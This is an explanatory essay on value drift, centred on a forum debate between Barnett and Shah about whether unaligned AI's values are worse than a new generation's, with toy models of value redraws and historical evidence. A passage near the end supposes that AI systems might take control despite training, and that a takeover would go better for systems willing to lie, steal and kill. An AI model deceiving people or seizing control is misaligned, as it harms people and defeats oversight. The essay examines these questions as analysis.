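# When a change in the world's values is worrying: correlation, shared background, control and "all else equal"

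## The question and the exchange that posed it

Value drift is change over time in the values of a society, a person or some other agent. Every society undergoes it, if only because people die and younger people who want somewhat different things take over their offices, votes and money. Most British voters of 1900 would have disliked much of what their great-grandchildren came to think about religion, empire and marriage, and few people today call that a catastrophe.

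Other changes in values look much more alarming. If an army conquered a country and brought up its children to despise everything their parents cared about, the parents would call it a disaster, although here too one set of values would only have replaced another. Writers on the long-term future ask about changes with no precedent, such as genetically engineering people or building artificial intelligence (AI) with goals its makers do not share. These changes, like the arrival of a new generation, could give power to beings whose values nobody today can know for certain. What makes one of these changes worse than another?

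### Values, drift and circumstances

Someone's values are what they want for its own sake and the standards they use to rank outcomes. For example, a man who pays extra for free-range eggs, and would do so even if nobody ever found out, values the welfare of hens.

A value-producing process is whatever causes the holders of power to have their values. Genes, upbringing, culture and competition all play a part, and for an AI system so does training. A girl who grows up on a farm with churchgoing parents will probably have different loyalties from her cousin in the city, and neither of them chose the process.

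In the forum post *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, Marisa (2019) noted that people use "value drift" in two senses. Some mean any change in values, while others mean only that a person becomes less motivated to act altruistically. The wider sense is the useful one, because the narrower sense makes drift bad almost by definition and so leaves nothing to ask about when it is worrying. For example, a man who cares less about winning quarrels after an anger-management course has undergone value drift in the wider sense, and his family welcomes the change. *Value drift*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, adds that such changes often go in directions nobody originally intended. That is true of many cases but does not belong in the definition, since parents sometimes move country so that their children will grow up with a different outlook.

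A claim that holds "all else equal" compares two situations that differ in only one respect. For example, a shorter commute is better than a longer one, all else equal. That isn't enough to decide which flat to rent when the one near the office also costs more and overlooks a car park.

People's behaviour can change without their values changing. Someone who moves to a city where the very rich and the very poor live side by side may notice after a few years that inequality angers her less. Her values may have changed, or seeing inequality every day may have dulled her reaction to it. One test is whether she regrets the change, because if she does, she is still applying her old standard. But if she also stops giving money to poor people abroad, it is hard to maintain that she values their welfare as much as she used to, even if she feels regret. The same confusion arises with whole societies.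 When birth rates fall as housing gets more expensive, people may still want children as much as their parents did, in which case cheaper housing would raise birth rates again without any change in values.

### Barnett's three moral views

The puzzle about generations came up in the comments under a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, asked how bad it would be if people built advanced AI that did not share human preferences. His answer depended on what one thinks matters, and he worked through three moral views:

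- **Total utilitarianism**, combined with a concern for the very long run: what matters most is that the universe eventually contains a great many happy beings.
- **Human species preservationism**: what matters most is that the human species continues, whether or not this produces the most happiness.
- **Concern for present people**: what matters most is the lives of those who exist now or will exist soon.

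Barnett argued that unaligned AI is not clearly bad on the utilitarian view, which gives no special weight to human preferences. If AI systems have experiences or preferences that count morally, satisfying their preferences is as good as satisfying ours, and they will presumably satisfy their own whether or not they are aligned with us.

This argument fails if unaligned systems would have no experiences. Barnett saw no good reason to think they were less likely to be conscious than aligned ones. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and people, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. Most theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that a machine could do. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might take conscious satisfaction in making them, much as a person does in owning a luxury watch.

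Barnett took more seriously the objection that aligned systems would be more likely to create happy beings, because some humans want this and aligned systems would too. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he replied that very few humans want it. Most people want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and many have convictions that conflict with utilitarian aims, such as that wild habitats should stay wild. AI systems that learn from human writing would pick up human moral concepts and could turn out more utilitarian than people are, which he considered a low bar. He tentatively concluded that aligning AI is "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian. Much of his argument is that there is no strong reason to expect a difference in either direction, which supports uncertainty better than neutrality.

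The two remaining views lead to firmer conclusions. Anyone who wants the species to continue should value alignment, and should also welcome a delay in building advanced AI if the risk to the species is more than negligible. Barnett rejected this view as speciesist. He observed that someone who held it would accept a hundred-year delay to a cure for ageing, and billions of premature deaths, to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today should value alignment too but has reason to dislike delay, because AI might make those people far richer and longer-lived. Barnett guessed that delay does them net harm unless AI carries at least a one-in-three chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He took that figure from a model by the economist Chad Jones, who got it using a utility function that places a high value on large gains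 in consumption. With more risk-averse functions, the acceptable risk in Jones's model is much lower, unless AI also reduces mortality.

### From unaligned AI to the next generation

The first objection under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* came from a commenter named Ryan. He thought nearly all the value a utilitarian would see in the future would come from people who set out to create it, so the side effects of ordinary economic life would hardly matter. Barnett asked him why humans should be more likely than unaligned AI to do this deliberately.

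Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety team, took up that question. The forum's listing *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* contains extracts from his dispute with Barnett. Shah wrote that we know some humans are total utilitarians but do not know what unaligned AI systems would value. He therefore found it "pretty wild" to think that utilitarian values would fare better under the AI systems. He added a toy model in which a person who lets the world's values be redrawn at random should expect their own values to lose most of their current weight.

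Barnett answered by asking whether this reaction applied equally to ordinary generational replacement. People alive now include some utilitarians and at least one person with exactly Shah's values, Shah himself, but nobody knows what the next generation will value. Its members will presumably keep our broad moral concepts, since they will be human and grow up in our culture, but Barnett had made nearly as strong a claim about AI systems that learn from human data. If it is wild to entrust utilitarian values to AI systems whose values are unknown, the same choice seems to need a defence when the the next generation's values are also unknown.

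Barnett tried to rebut two easy replies in advance. The first is that the next generation will still be human. He thought this treated moral values as innate, a bold claim for which he saw little evidence. The second is that we have seen many human generations and know roughly how values pass from one to the next. But utilitarianism barely existed as part of any culture 500 or 1,000 years ago, which Barnett took as a sign that it may be fragile among humans too. He granted that values change more slowly from parents to children than they might with AI, but suggested that Shah should perhaps care about ordinary drift in human values almost as much as about unaligned AI. He drew the same parallel in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he wrote that he would grant unaligned AI some control of the future just as he would grant it to human children who do not share his exact values.

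Shah accepted part of this. He would think it very bad if future people came to believe that the only glory lies in war and in enslaving one's enemies, and could impose that belief on the reachable universe. But he was less worried about future people than about unaligned AI, because he shared much more background with future people and so expected their values to be closer to his own. He said this did not require values to be innate, since some values may suit many human cultures but not a culture of AI systems. He was also less worried because he thought people might soon set values much more deliberately than slow cultural change does now.

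Barnett and Shah had a smaller disagreement about what someone who fears generational drift should do. Barnett thought that such a person should try to keep the present generation alive, because later generations will by assumption have different values. This would bring them close to his view that present people are what matters. Shah found the inference baffling. He expected plenty of future people to agree with him more than many of his contemporaries do, and he thought it far better to spread one's values than to preserve everyone who happens to be alive. Barnett replied that he had been talking about preserving a generation's values, which is a different aim from spreading one's own, whereas Shah had meant his own values all along.

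### Five test cases

Besides the next generation and unaligned AI, Barnett then proposed three other changes that could greatly alter the values people now hold: genetically engineering humans, uploading humans (running their minds on computers), and a conscious alien species of roughly human ability migrating to Earth through a portal. He agreed that in each case Shah would share less background with the newcomers than with ordinary future humans. But he denied that the result would clearly be worse by an impartial utilitarian standard, which he wanted to distinguish from the values that existing humans happen to hold.

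Shah replied that his toy model had a narrower purpose than Barnett supposed. It showed only why a redraw looks bad, all else equal, to someone who already has values. In any real case all else is not equal, and the right amount of worry depends on how far the new values correlate with the old. Across the thread he gave a verdict on every case:

| Change | Shah's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
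| The next generation of humans | Some worry, but less than about unaligned AI | Much more background in common with people now |
| Genetic engineering of humans | Broadly fine | He still expects a high correlation between values |
| Uploading of humans | Broadly fine | The same |
| Arrival of human-level aliens | More worrying than human-level unaligned AI, less worrying than unaligned AI in general | We have less control over aliens than over AI, but the aliens are not superintelligent |
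| Unaligned AI in general | The most worrying of the five | Its values could stop correlating with his to a degree he would be surprised to find in the other cases |

Shah added that he had barely thought about engineering, uploading or aliens and could easily change his mind. The table therefore records one informed person's quick judgements and is weak evidence about what uploads or aliens would value. His reasons are more useful than the judgements themselves, because they differ from row to row. He placed the aliens above human-level AI because people would have less say over them, not because their values would be stranger.

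The last row also depends on what "unaligned" means, which Barnett and Shah had understood differently. Late in the thread, Barnett explained that he meant the systems engineers would build by default, without a large research effort on alignment. Engineers would still train these systems to behave in human-compatible ways. The systems would be unaligned only in the sense that most employees are, because they would not share their employer's exact preferences but would be mostly docile. When Shah asked for the definition, he had said that he might well end up agreeing with Barnett, but would then describe the outcome as fairly successful alignment. Shah's strongest worry is therefore about systems that are much more capable than people and much less like people than the systems Barnett expected.

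Shah appeals to correlation (how closely two sets of values agree in ranking and scoring possible outcomes) and shared background (the causes of values that two groups have in common). He also appeals to control (the ability to choose, influence or correct the values a process produces) and power (the ability of the new value-holders to shape the world to their values). The words "all else equal" limit what can be concluded from a redraw alone. Barnett's questions add the measure (the set of values by which someone judges a change better or worse) and the default path (what would happen to values if the change did not occur). Neither man spent much time on how to tell moral learning from mere change, though people rely on some such distinction when they think, for example, that their great-grandparents were wrong about empire.

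## Why redrawing values looks bad to those who hold them

Shah's toy model starts from a list of a million sets of values that someone could hold while sharing humanity's broad moral concepts. One of them is his own, which he calls "Rohin's values". The sets that humans actually hold are a random selection from the list, and so are the sets that unaligned AI systems would end up with. Every set is equally likely to be selected, and all the sets in a selection have equal influence over the future.

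Shah knows that the human selection contains his values, but he does not know whether the other selection does. His figures imply that humans hold 1,000 of the million sets, so his set has a share of 1/1,000.

For the AI systems he can only work out an expected share, the average over all the ways the draw could go. If the draw picks S sets, the chance that his is among them is S/1,000,000. If it is, it gets 1/S of the influence, and otherwise it gets nothing:

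expected share = S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

The expected share of influence for Shah's values doesn't depend on S, the size of the draw. With S = 10, his values have a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a tenth of the influence. With S = 500,000, they have an even chance of getting 1/500,000 of it. Either way, the expected share is one millionth, so he should expect to lose 99.9% of the share he has now.

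Shah loses because he already has a place in the selection, and redrawing the values would replace it with a small chance of one. His loss doesn't depend on the AI systems having nasty values, since their values come from the same list as everybody else's.

### Partial and repeated redraws

Few real changes replace everybody's values at once. Shah did not write out a formula for partial redraws, but his reasoning extends to them easily. Let w be the share of influence that a set of values has now, and let b be its base rate, the share it would get on average from a fresh draw. Let c be retention, the fraction of influence that keeps its present values through the change. The part that keeps its values contributes c·w and the redrawn part contributes (1 − c)·b on average, so:

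expected share afterwards = c·w + (1 − c)·b

Subtracting w gives the expected change:

expected change = (1 − c)(b − w)

Here are three cases for someone whose values now have a share of 0.001:

| Case | c | b | Expected share afterwards | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full redraw, as in Shah's model | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −0.000999 (a loss of 99.9%) |
| Redraw of a tenth of influence | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.0009001 | −0.0000999 (a loss of about 10%) |
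| Full redraw with a high base rate | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | +0.009 (a tenfold gain) |

Higher retention shrinks the loss but can never turn it into a gain. Whether to expect a loss or a gain depends only on whether the values have more influence now than a fresh draw would give them on average. The third row roughly matches Barnett's suggestion in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that AI systems could be at least as utilitarian as humans, who set a low bar. Much of his disagreement with Shah is therefore about the size of b, an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

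Even with 90% retention, losses compound if the change keeps happening. If each generation keeps nine tenths of the previous generation's values and redraws the rest with the same base rate, less than half of all influence still has its original values after seven generations, and only about a tenth does after 22. The expected share moves gradually from w towards b and ends up where a sudden redraw would have put it. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, made much the same argument without the arithmetic in *Value Deathism*. He wrote that people find it easy to treat gradual drift as business as usual, but that the end result is as bad as that of a sudden change. This conclusion holds only if the losses compound. If some families or institutions pass their values on almost intact for as long as the process runs, slow drift stops well short of a full redraw.

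Retention can also fall without anybody dying. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. The essay predicts that people with advanced technology will do vastly more reflecting than anyone has so far, so people's agreement today is weak evidence that they would still agree afterwards.

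Not every change of mind should count as a loss, though. A commenter on *Value Deathism* said that one of their present values was that their values should update in response to future events. For someone like that, an update of the right kind belongs in c.

### Who loses

Shares of influence add up to one before and after a redraw, so any influence that some values lose goes to others. In Shah's model, the 1,000 sets of values that humans hold lose 0.000999 each, and the other 999,000 sets gain 0.000001 each. The losses and the gains both total 0.999, and an onlooker with no values would have no reason to mind the change.

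The model therefore gives a reason for worry only to people who already hold values. A British imperialist in 1900 could have used the same arithmetic to justify dreading the present day, and by his own standards he would have been right. Barnett has written that privileging "human values" over "AI values" is largely arbitrary from an impartial moral perspective, and the arithmetic is consistent with that view. But an impartial utilitarian also has values at stake. If utilitarian values now have more influence than a redraw would give them, the redraw is bad by the utilitarian's own standard, even if that standard is impartial between humans and machines.

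People can care about their share of a future they will not live to see. A commenter under *Value Deathism* made this point with an imaginary offer of $1,000, paid one year before your death, on condition that someone tortures your family one minute after it. Hardly anyone would accept, because people care about what happens after they die, which is all the model requires.

Someone can mind losing influence without trying to prevent it. Another commenter under the same post said that it would be great to be undisputed ruler of the universe, but that they didn't try to become one because they were unlikely to succeed and trying would be counterproductive. Nesov would presumably answer that a loss is still a loss when nobody can prevent it. That seems right, but it also means that a large negative number in the table doesn't by itself justify any particular policy.

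### How much depends on the assumptions

The base rate of one in a million comes entirely from uniform sampling, the assumption that every set of values is equally likely. The processes that actually produce values probably favour some outcomes. A society whose members admire treachery will have trouble holding together, so loyalty is likely to recur. Barnett thought something similar might be true of utilitarianism. He argued that creating lots of good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of minds could arrive at, much as many civilisations could think of building pyramids.

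The result also depends on how finely one divides values. Suppose Shah would be just as happy with any of 10,000 sets on the list that are close to his own. A fresh draw gives these sets 1% of the influence on average. Humanity's present 1,000 sets should already include about eleven of them, his own and about ten others by chance, which gives them a share of about 1.1%. A full redraw would therefore reduce their share by about 9%, compared with 99.9% for Shah's exact values. People who would be happy with a wide range of values can expect to lose much less from a redraw than people who would be happy with only a few.

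It is less clear whether anyone's values are that broad. Forethought argues that even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and about which kinds of brains or other physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are no moral facts to settle such questions, it sees no reason to expect the two to agree. Their disagreement matters little while both want to cure the same diseases. But if they had enough technology to pursue their aims exactly, each might think the other's ideal future lacks most of the possible value.

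Shah's assumption of equal weights matters a great deal for present influence but hardly at all for the fresh draw, where each of the million sets gets a millionth on average even if the draw gives out unequal shares at random. Shah's values start with a share of 1/1,000 only because the model gives all 1,000 human sets equal influence. If he were instead the only person with exactly his values among eight billion people with equal influence, his share would be one eight-billionth, and a fresh draw with a base rate of one in a million would multiply it by 8,000. So a redraw looks bad to people who hold a value, such as total utilitarians, only if that value now has more influence than it would get by chance.

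The formula for partial redraws also requires that the influence which keeps its values be a representative sample of all present influence. If utilitarians had unusually few children and lost their posts sooner than other people, 90% of all influence could keep its values while hardly any utilitarian influence did.

Finally, the model assumes that having twice the share of the world's resources is twice as good. Trade could make that false. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could end up with most of them while owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other collectors would rather have his money. Similarly, people with common-sense values might be content with the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to total utilitarians. If trade always worked this well, Shah's outcome would depend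 on whether his values were drawn at all, and the size of the draw would no longer cancel out. His chance of getting nearly everything he wanted would be 1 in 1,000 with a draw of 1,000 sets and 1 in 2 with a draw of 500,000.

Trade often achieves less than this. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a later Forethought essay, considers two groups that each want as much as possible of different things, with no diminishing returns. Even a near-perfect compromise between them only doubles what each gets. The essay finds much larger gains where people share a goal. For example, a million people might each own a galaxy and care a thousand times more about filling a galaxy with simulations of themselves than about filling it with happy civilisations, while caring nothing for other people's simulations. If everyone acts alone, everyone makes simulations. If they all agree to create happy civilisations,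 each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off by their own values.

Such an agreement needs something like taxation, because each owner would prefer that the others contribute while they go on making simulations. It also depends on people's preferences, since some people would keep spending the same fraction of their budget on each purpose however good the bargain became. Where the agreement works, losing one's exact values from the mix does little harm if the newcomers share the common goal, and a great deal if they do not. How closely the new values agree with the old may then matter more than the share that any exact set of values keeps.

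Shah offered the model only as an all-else-equal argument and said that how much to actually worry depends on correlation. Barnett at first read it as a claim that utilitarianism is a fluke that would probably not appear in a second draw from human values. Shah had made utilitarianism a fluke in the model because he thought that was Barnett's view. Shah himself thought utilitarianism might well have been a likely development among humans, and he agreed that the model did not capture this.

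### Do arbitrary causes weaken the case for keeping values?

The comparison with a raffle can make a person's values look less worth defending, since a winning ticket has no more merit than a losing one. Some people who would let values drift argue roughly that you care about distant strangers because of the books you happened to read and the friends you happened to make, so it is acceptable if your life changes and you stop caring.

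This argument needs the normative premise that a value has no claim on us if the process that caused it could have gone differently. The usual reply is that every value came from such a process, so the premise can't help us decide which values to give up. It counts against opposition to torture as much as against a taste for luxury watches. It also counts against respect for people's freedom to change their minds, which is one of the better reasons for letting values drift.

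Facts about causes cannot establish the premise by themselves either. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard made a related point to the economist Robin Hanson. Someone who criticises her own values for being inconsistent does so because she values consistency, which she isn't questioning for the moment. If she loves buying dresses but also wants space in her bedroom, she can take the wish for space as given and ask whether she should stop buying dresses. Anyone who wants to discard values because of their origins must likewise take some other value as given, and people who don't share that value have no reason to agree.

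Philosophers have a parallel dispute about beliefs. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot describes an argument by Cohen that seems to show it is irrational to keep a belief once you know that your upbringing is why you hold it rather than a rival one. Boot considers the argument fallacious.

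Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, also denies that a belief is irrational merely because something with no bearing on its truth influenced it. Every belief has some such influence, so otherwise we would have to doubt nearly everything. But she rejects Ronald Dworkin's view that someone with good reasons for a belief can count a helpful upbringing as luck and keep believing it. She replies that someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief. On her account, the history of a belief matters when it is evidence of error.

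The debate about drift needs the same qualification. It is controversial whether values can be true or false, but they can conflict with the standards of the person who holds them. Suppose a man despises a neighbouring nation and then learns that wartime propagandists invented the atrocities he heard about as a boy. He has a reason to drop his contempt, because he thought it fair to despise people only for things they had really done. If he learns only that he would have felt differently had he grown up across the border, he does not yet know which of the two upbringings is misleading, if either is.

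Evolutionary debunking arguments are meant to show that the problem is much more general. They typically start from the claim that natural selection shaped human moral attitudes to help our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments recommend drastic revisions to human values. These arguments are more threatening than the observation that we might have valued something else, because they describe a particular way for the process that formed our values to go wrong. However, they usually assume that there is a moral truth for evolution to have missed. A parent who doubts that assumption can accept the evolutionary explanation of parental love without seeing it as a reason to love her children less.

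## Shared background as evidence about future values

Knowing what caused someone's values helps predict what others will value, even if it gives nobody a reason to discard those values. Two sisters who grew up on the same farm will probably agree with each other more than with a stranger from another continent, because they had the same parents and school and share many genes. If a family in the city had adopted one of them at birth, you would expect them to agree less, but still more than strangers do. Shah made this kind of inference when he trusted future people more than unaligned AI.

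A simple model makes the inference explicit. Suppose the score a group gives to each possible outcome is the sum of three parts, which come from its biology, its culture and causes peculiar to the group. Suppose also that the parts vary independently across outcomes, that a shared cause affects both groups in the same way, and that both groups' scores vary by the same amount overall. The correlation ρ between their scores is then:

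ρ = variation due to shared causes / total variation

Suppose biology accounts for 40% of the variation in values, culture for 40%, and causes specific to each group for the other 20%. Two generations with the same biology and culture then have a correlation of 0.8 in their values. A group with our culture but an unrelated biology has a correlation of 0.4 with us, and a group that shares neither has a correlation of zero. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

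The model's assumptions can make its correlations too high or too low. Culture often works through biology. For example, novels about bereavement affect readers who can grieve, while a mind that cannot grieve might learn to write such novels without minding anyone's death. Removing the biology would then also remove part of what the culture contributes, and the correlation would fall below 0.4. But different causes sometimes have the same result, as when birds and bats evolved wings separately. If some values suit almost any mind that has to live among others, even minds that share no background with us will share some of our values.

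The five changes that Shah and Barnett discussed remove different causes:

| Newcomers | Background in common with people now | Background missing or altered |
|---|---|---|
| The next generation | Human biology, human parents, the cultural record | Some of the present generation's experiences |
| Genetically engineered humans | Human parents, the cultural record, much of human biology | Whatever the engineers change |
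| Uploaded humans | The memories and habits of the people copied | A living body, and perhaps ageing and death |
| Human-level aliens | Probably evolution by natural selection | Human biology and human culture |
| AI trained on human data | Much of the cultural record | Evolution, a human brain, a childhood |

Counting the entries in each row would be a poor way to predict values. In another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant expected his considered values to resemble those of other humans because he was human. Someone objected that he also belongs to other categories, such as beings trained on twenty-first-century culture, which includes future AI systems but excludes everyone from the twelfth century. The reply was that people's brains learn in much the same way and in much the same surroundings, whereas AI systems differ in both respects. Settling such a dispute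 about a particular value requires knowing what produced that value. For example, a taste for detective novels could survive the loss of human biology more easily than a parent's love for a child.

### Do shared values have to be innate?

Barnett suggested that moral values are either innate, which he doubted, or cultural and liable to drift among humans too. Shah proposed a third possibility, that a value can suit many human cultures without being innate.

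People on several continents worked out how to build bridges without having a gene for it, because people keep needing to cross rivers and cannot fly. Intelligent birds could inherit all our engineering textbooks and have little use for the chapters on bridges. Similarly, every human society has to get adults to feed children who will be helpless for years, so it has good reason to praise parents who do this and shame those who don't. AI systems that can copy themselves would lack this reason, because they have no children to feed.

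This answer works, but it makes shared humanity a less permanent safeguard. If values recur because people keep facing the same problems, we should expect values to change when the problems change. Very long lives, or machines that do all the work, could remove some of the conditions that have kept human cultures alike. Shared background is therefore better evidence about the values of people born next year than about those of people born in 500 years.

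Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubted that people took up farming in the Neolithic Revolution because they had grown less egalitarian or fonder of slavery. He attributed the change in their values, to a significant degree, to changes in their technology and economy. He guessed that without technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

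Someone else in that discussion offered vegetarianism as a counterexample, since it has for centuries been far more common in India than in southern China, even though the two regions have fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that cultures can vary almost at random and that the variation can last. Europe has been mostly Christian, and the Middle East mostly Muslim, for more than a thousand years. But he expected technology to matter more over long enough periods, because it affects which kinds of society arise and survive. He added that random drift might become more important if these selection pressures grew much weaker. That would reduce the convergence Shah was counting on, even among humans.

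### How far culture can bend people

Robin Hanson sees little reason for people who worry about value drift to focus on AI. He has written that human cultures can already express a very wide range of values, and he sees no obvious limits to that range. *How Plastic Are Values?* takes an example from Joseph Henrich's book on cultural evolution. Chilli peppers contain a chemical that repels mammals by activating a pain channel, but about a quarter of the world's adults now eat them routinely. If culture can get people to seek out that pain, it can presumably get them to want many other things that their bodies did not prepare them for.

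Hanson accepts that AI could in principle have any values. In the shorter run, though, he expects AI systems to take over human jobs and work close to humans, which would keep the systems' values within a narrower range. Garfinkel replies that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI systems would not need to share those biases.

Hanson and Garfinkel could both be right, because Hanson describes which values people can have and Garfinkel describes how likely they are to have them. The range of possible values can be wide even if most cultures end up in a small part of it. The correlation between present and future values depends on these likelihoods, so Hanson's point defeats Shah's inference only if human cultures are about as likely to end up in one part of the range as in another. The breadth of the range becomes more important when somebody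 steers a culture on purpose, because they can choose values that the culture would be unlikely to reach otherwise.

### Why are any humans utilitarians?

Shah proposed applying the common-cause argument to a single value, utilitarianism, by asking why any humans are utilitarians and whether the same reasons would apply to unaligned AI. If people become utilitarians mainly because the idea is simple to express in concepts that AI systems share, the systems may arrive at it too. But Shah thought the explanation also had to mention that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. To the extent that AI systems lack these features, he expected fewer of them to be utilitarians.

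In a separate discussion, a forum participant explained how he became a utilitarian. He cared about some beings' experiences, thought it arbitrary to exclude others, and so kept extending his concern to more beings. To become a utilitarian this way, a mind needs both some initial concern for others' experiences and a dislike of arbitrary distinctions. An AI system could dislike arbitrary distinctions but have no such concern to extend.

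Barnett defended the explanation from simplicity with his comparison to pyramids. Humans are not very interested in building pyramids, so he saw no reason to think our interest was unusually high, and thought aliens or AI systems might easily match it. Shah guessed that people had built pyramids because they were especially easy to build at the time, and he expected AI systems to build fewer. Barnett objected that ease of building gives neither humans nor AI systems a special reason to build them in future. Shah then pointed out that no human he knew of wants to maximise the number of pyramids, whereas some humans are utilitarians. This seriously weakens the analogy, because a redraw could reduce the influence of utilitarianism but not that of a value nobody holds.

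Barnett's argument from training data is stronger. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he conceded that an AI could learn human concepts without human preferences, but he expected the concepts to play a large part in forming its preferences. He told Shah that engineers also shape these systems to do human-like jobs and be compatible with people, and he guessed that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average human. Shah objected that much of this described the results of alignment work. When Barnett wrote that systems were under pressure to be "inhumanly altruistic and kind", Shah cited "inhumanly" as an example of how they would differ from people. If a system is kind because engineers reward kindness, its kindness has a different cause from a person's, so experience with kind people is a poor guide to what it would do without the rewards.

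They also disagreed about whether AI systems would have the feelings that Shah's explanation requires. Barnett gave the example of the octopus, and Shah replied that it suggests only that consciousness is a common product of intelligence that *evolved*. An animal has to learn and think with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may be a solution to that problem. In AI training, an algorithm outside the network uses a score to adjust the network, which does not receive the score as an input. Shah gave an explanation of this kind roughly a 20% chance and called the number "very made-up". When Barnett suggested that AI systems might be *more* conscious than humans, Shah answered that it mainly mattered whether they felt pleasure and pain at all.

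Barnett divided empathy into modelling other people's experiences, which he expected any capable AI to do, and sharing their emotions, which he granted AI systems might not do. He doubted that utilitarians need to share emotions, citing an anecdotal impression that explicit utilitarianism is more common among autistic people, who are often described as sharing others' emotions less. Shah thought this could be true among humans, almost all of whom share others' emotions to some extent, without being evidence about minds that never do. Barnett thought real-world data should count for more than intuitions. Shah replied that extrapolating so far beyond the human cases would have a terrible track record. Shah seems right, because a comparison between people with more and less empathy doesn't include anyone who lacks it entirely.

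These replies rested on a more general argument. Shah expected AI systems to differ from people, and therefore to have, on average, fewer of the properties that people have. This is persuasive for a property that nearly everybody has, such as some capacity for empathy, since another kind of mind can hardly have it more often. It is less persuasive for a rare property. Suppose 1% of people are utilitarians. If there is a 95% chance that no AI systems are utilitarians and a 5% chance that a fifth of them are, the expected proportion among AI systems is also 1%. Shah could therefore be right that there would probably be no utilitarian AI systems, even if Barnett was right that the expected proportion is no lower than among humans.

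Barnett offered a reason to expect some very utilitarian AI systems. Many people have intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, and AI systems might not share them. Shah replied that AI systems might not share people's utilitarian intuitions either, and that a mind without either set of intuitions would not be utilitarian. Barnett denied that the two possibilities were symmetric but did not explain why in the thread.

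Despite their long argument, Barnett and Shah agreed on some points about utilitarianism. Barnett agreed that there were weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian than unaligned AI. Shah agreed that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for a total utilitarian, and thought it could plausibly be negative. But he still considered his argument from difference much stronger than all of Barnett's arguments combined.

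Two other arguments from the forum support Shah's side. The first is that evolution had to give people drives that a growing brain could discover and adapt to many circumstances, whereas training has no such genetic bottleneck and could produce much more specific drives. The second concerns which AI systems would end up in charge. Engineers will train systems to be nice, but also to obey people and not to disempower them. If AI systems took control anyway, the training would have failed in an important respect, so it would be less reasonable to assume that it had made them nice. A takeover would also be more likely to succeed if the systems were willing to lie, steal and kill.

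### Would history produce the same values again?

History is evidence about b, the average share of influence a value would get from a fresh draw. Utilitarianism arrived late, which Barnett took as a sign of fragility. This suggests that ordinary human life does not reliably produce utilitarianism, and that shared humanity gives a utilitarian little assurance about the next thousand years.

For a while, Barnett and Shah used "contingent" in different senses. Shah meant that utilitarianism might easily never have arisen in human history, while Barnett meant that humans are unusually utilitarian compared with aliens, AI systems and other possible minds. After they cleared this up, Shah added that, on balance, he thought utilitarianism was more contingent for unaligned AI than for humans.

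A much older case supports Shah's suggestion that humans may have been fairly likely to develop utilitarianism. In China, from the fifth century BC, the philosopher Mozi and his followers judged customs and policies by whether they benefited everyone, counting wealth, a large population and social order as benefits. Their view was a form of consequentialism, the wider family of views that judge acts by their results, though it differed from the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to maximise happiness. It arose more than two thousand years before Bentham and independently of European philosophy. However, the Mohists died out as a movement within a few centuries, which also matters because b measures influence.

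Mohism is better evidence about b than utilitarianism's success in modern Britain. We would probably not be asking about utilitarianism if it had never caught on anywhere, so we were bound to find at least one success. Independent cases such as Mohism avoid this problem, but there have been few civilisations, and many of them learned from one another.

Historians and philosophers disagree about how likely the abolition of slavery was. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that it was far from inevitable. He imagines re-running history a hundred times to today's level of technology, and thinks it more likely than not that between 10 and 90 of the re-runs would still have more than 1% of their population in slavery. If he is right, our agreement about slavery is due in large part to luck, and people who share our biology and technology could easily have lacked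 it.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his collaborators saw much more regularity in how values change. On their account, people who grow up with material security come to care more about personal autonomy, equality and the environment, even in societies with very different starting points. If they are right, a re-run of history that made people as rich and educated as they are now would probably turn many of them against slavery. Christian Welzel, who worked in the same tradition, also found that old differences persist. A country's culture zone explains about 70% of the variation in how democratic or autocratic countries are. That figure has hardly changed in 120 years, although the worldwide balance between democracy and autocracy has shifted a great deal.

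This research supports the common-cause argument, since societies that go through similar changes acquire similar values. It is a better guide to countries following a path that others have already taken than to the first countries to change. Few people could have predicted that the prosperity of the 1950s and 1960s would produce a generation that cared about the environment and sexual freedom, though it makes sense in hindsight. And even if wealth reliably makes people more tolerant, it need not make them care about the distant future. Inglehart's mechanism also depends on whether human needs were met, such as having enough to eat as a child. AI systems have no childhood, so their values could be unpredictable even if human values follow prosperity everywhere.

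### What surveys show about agreement

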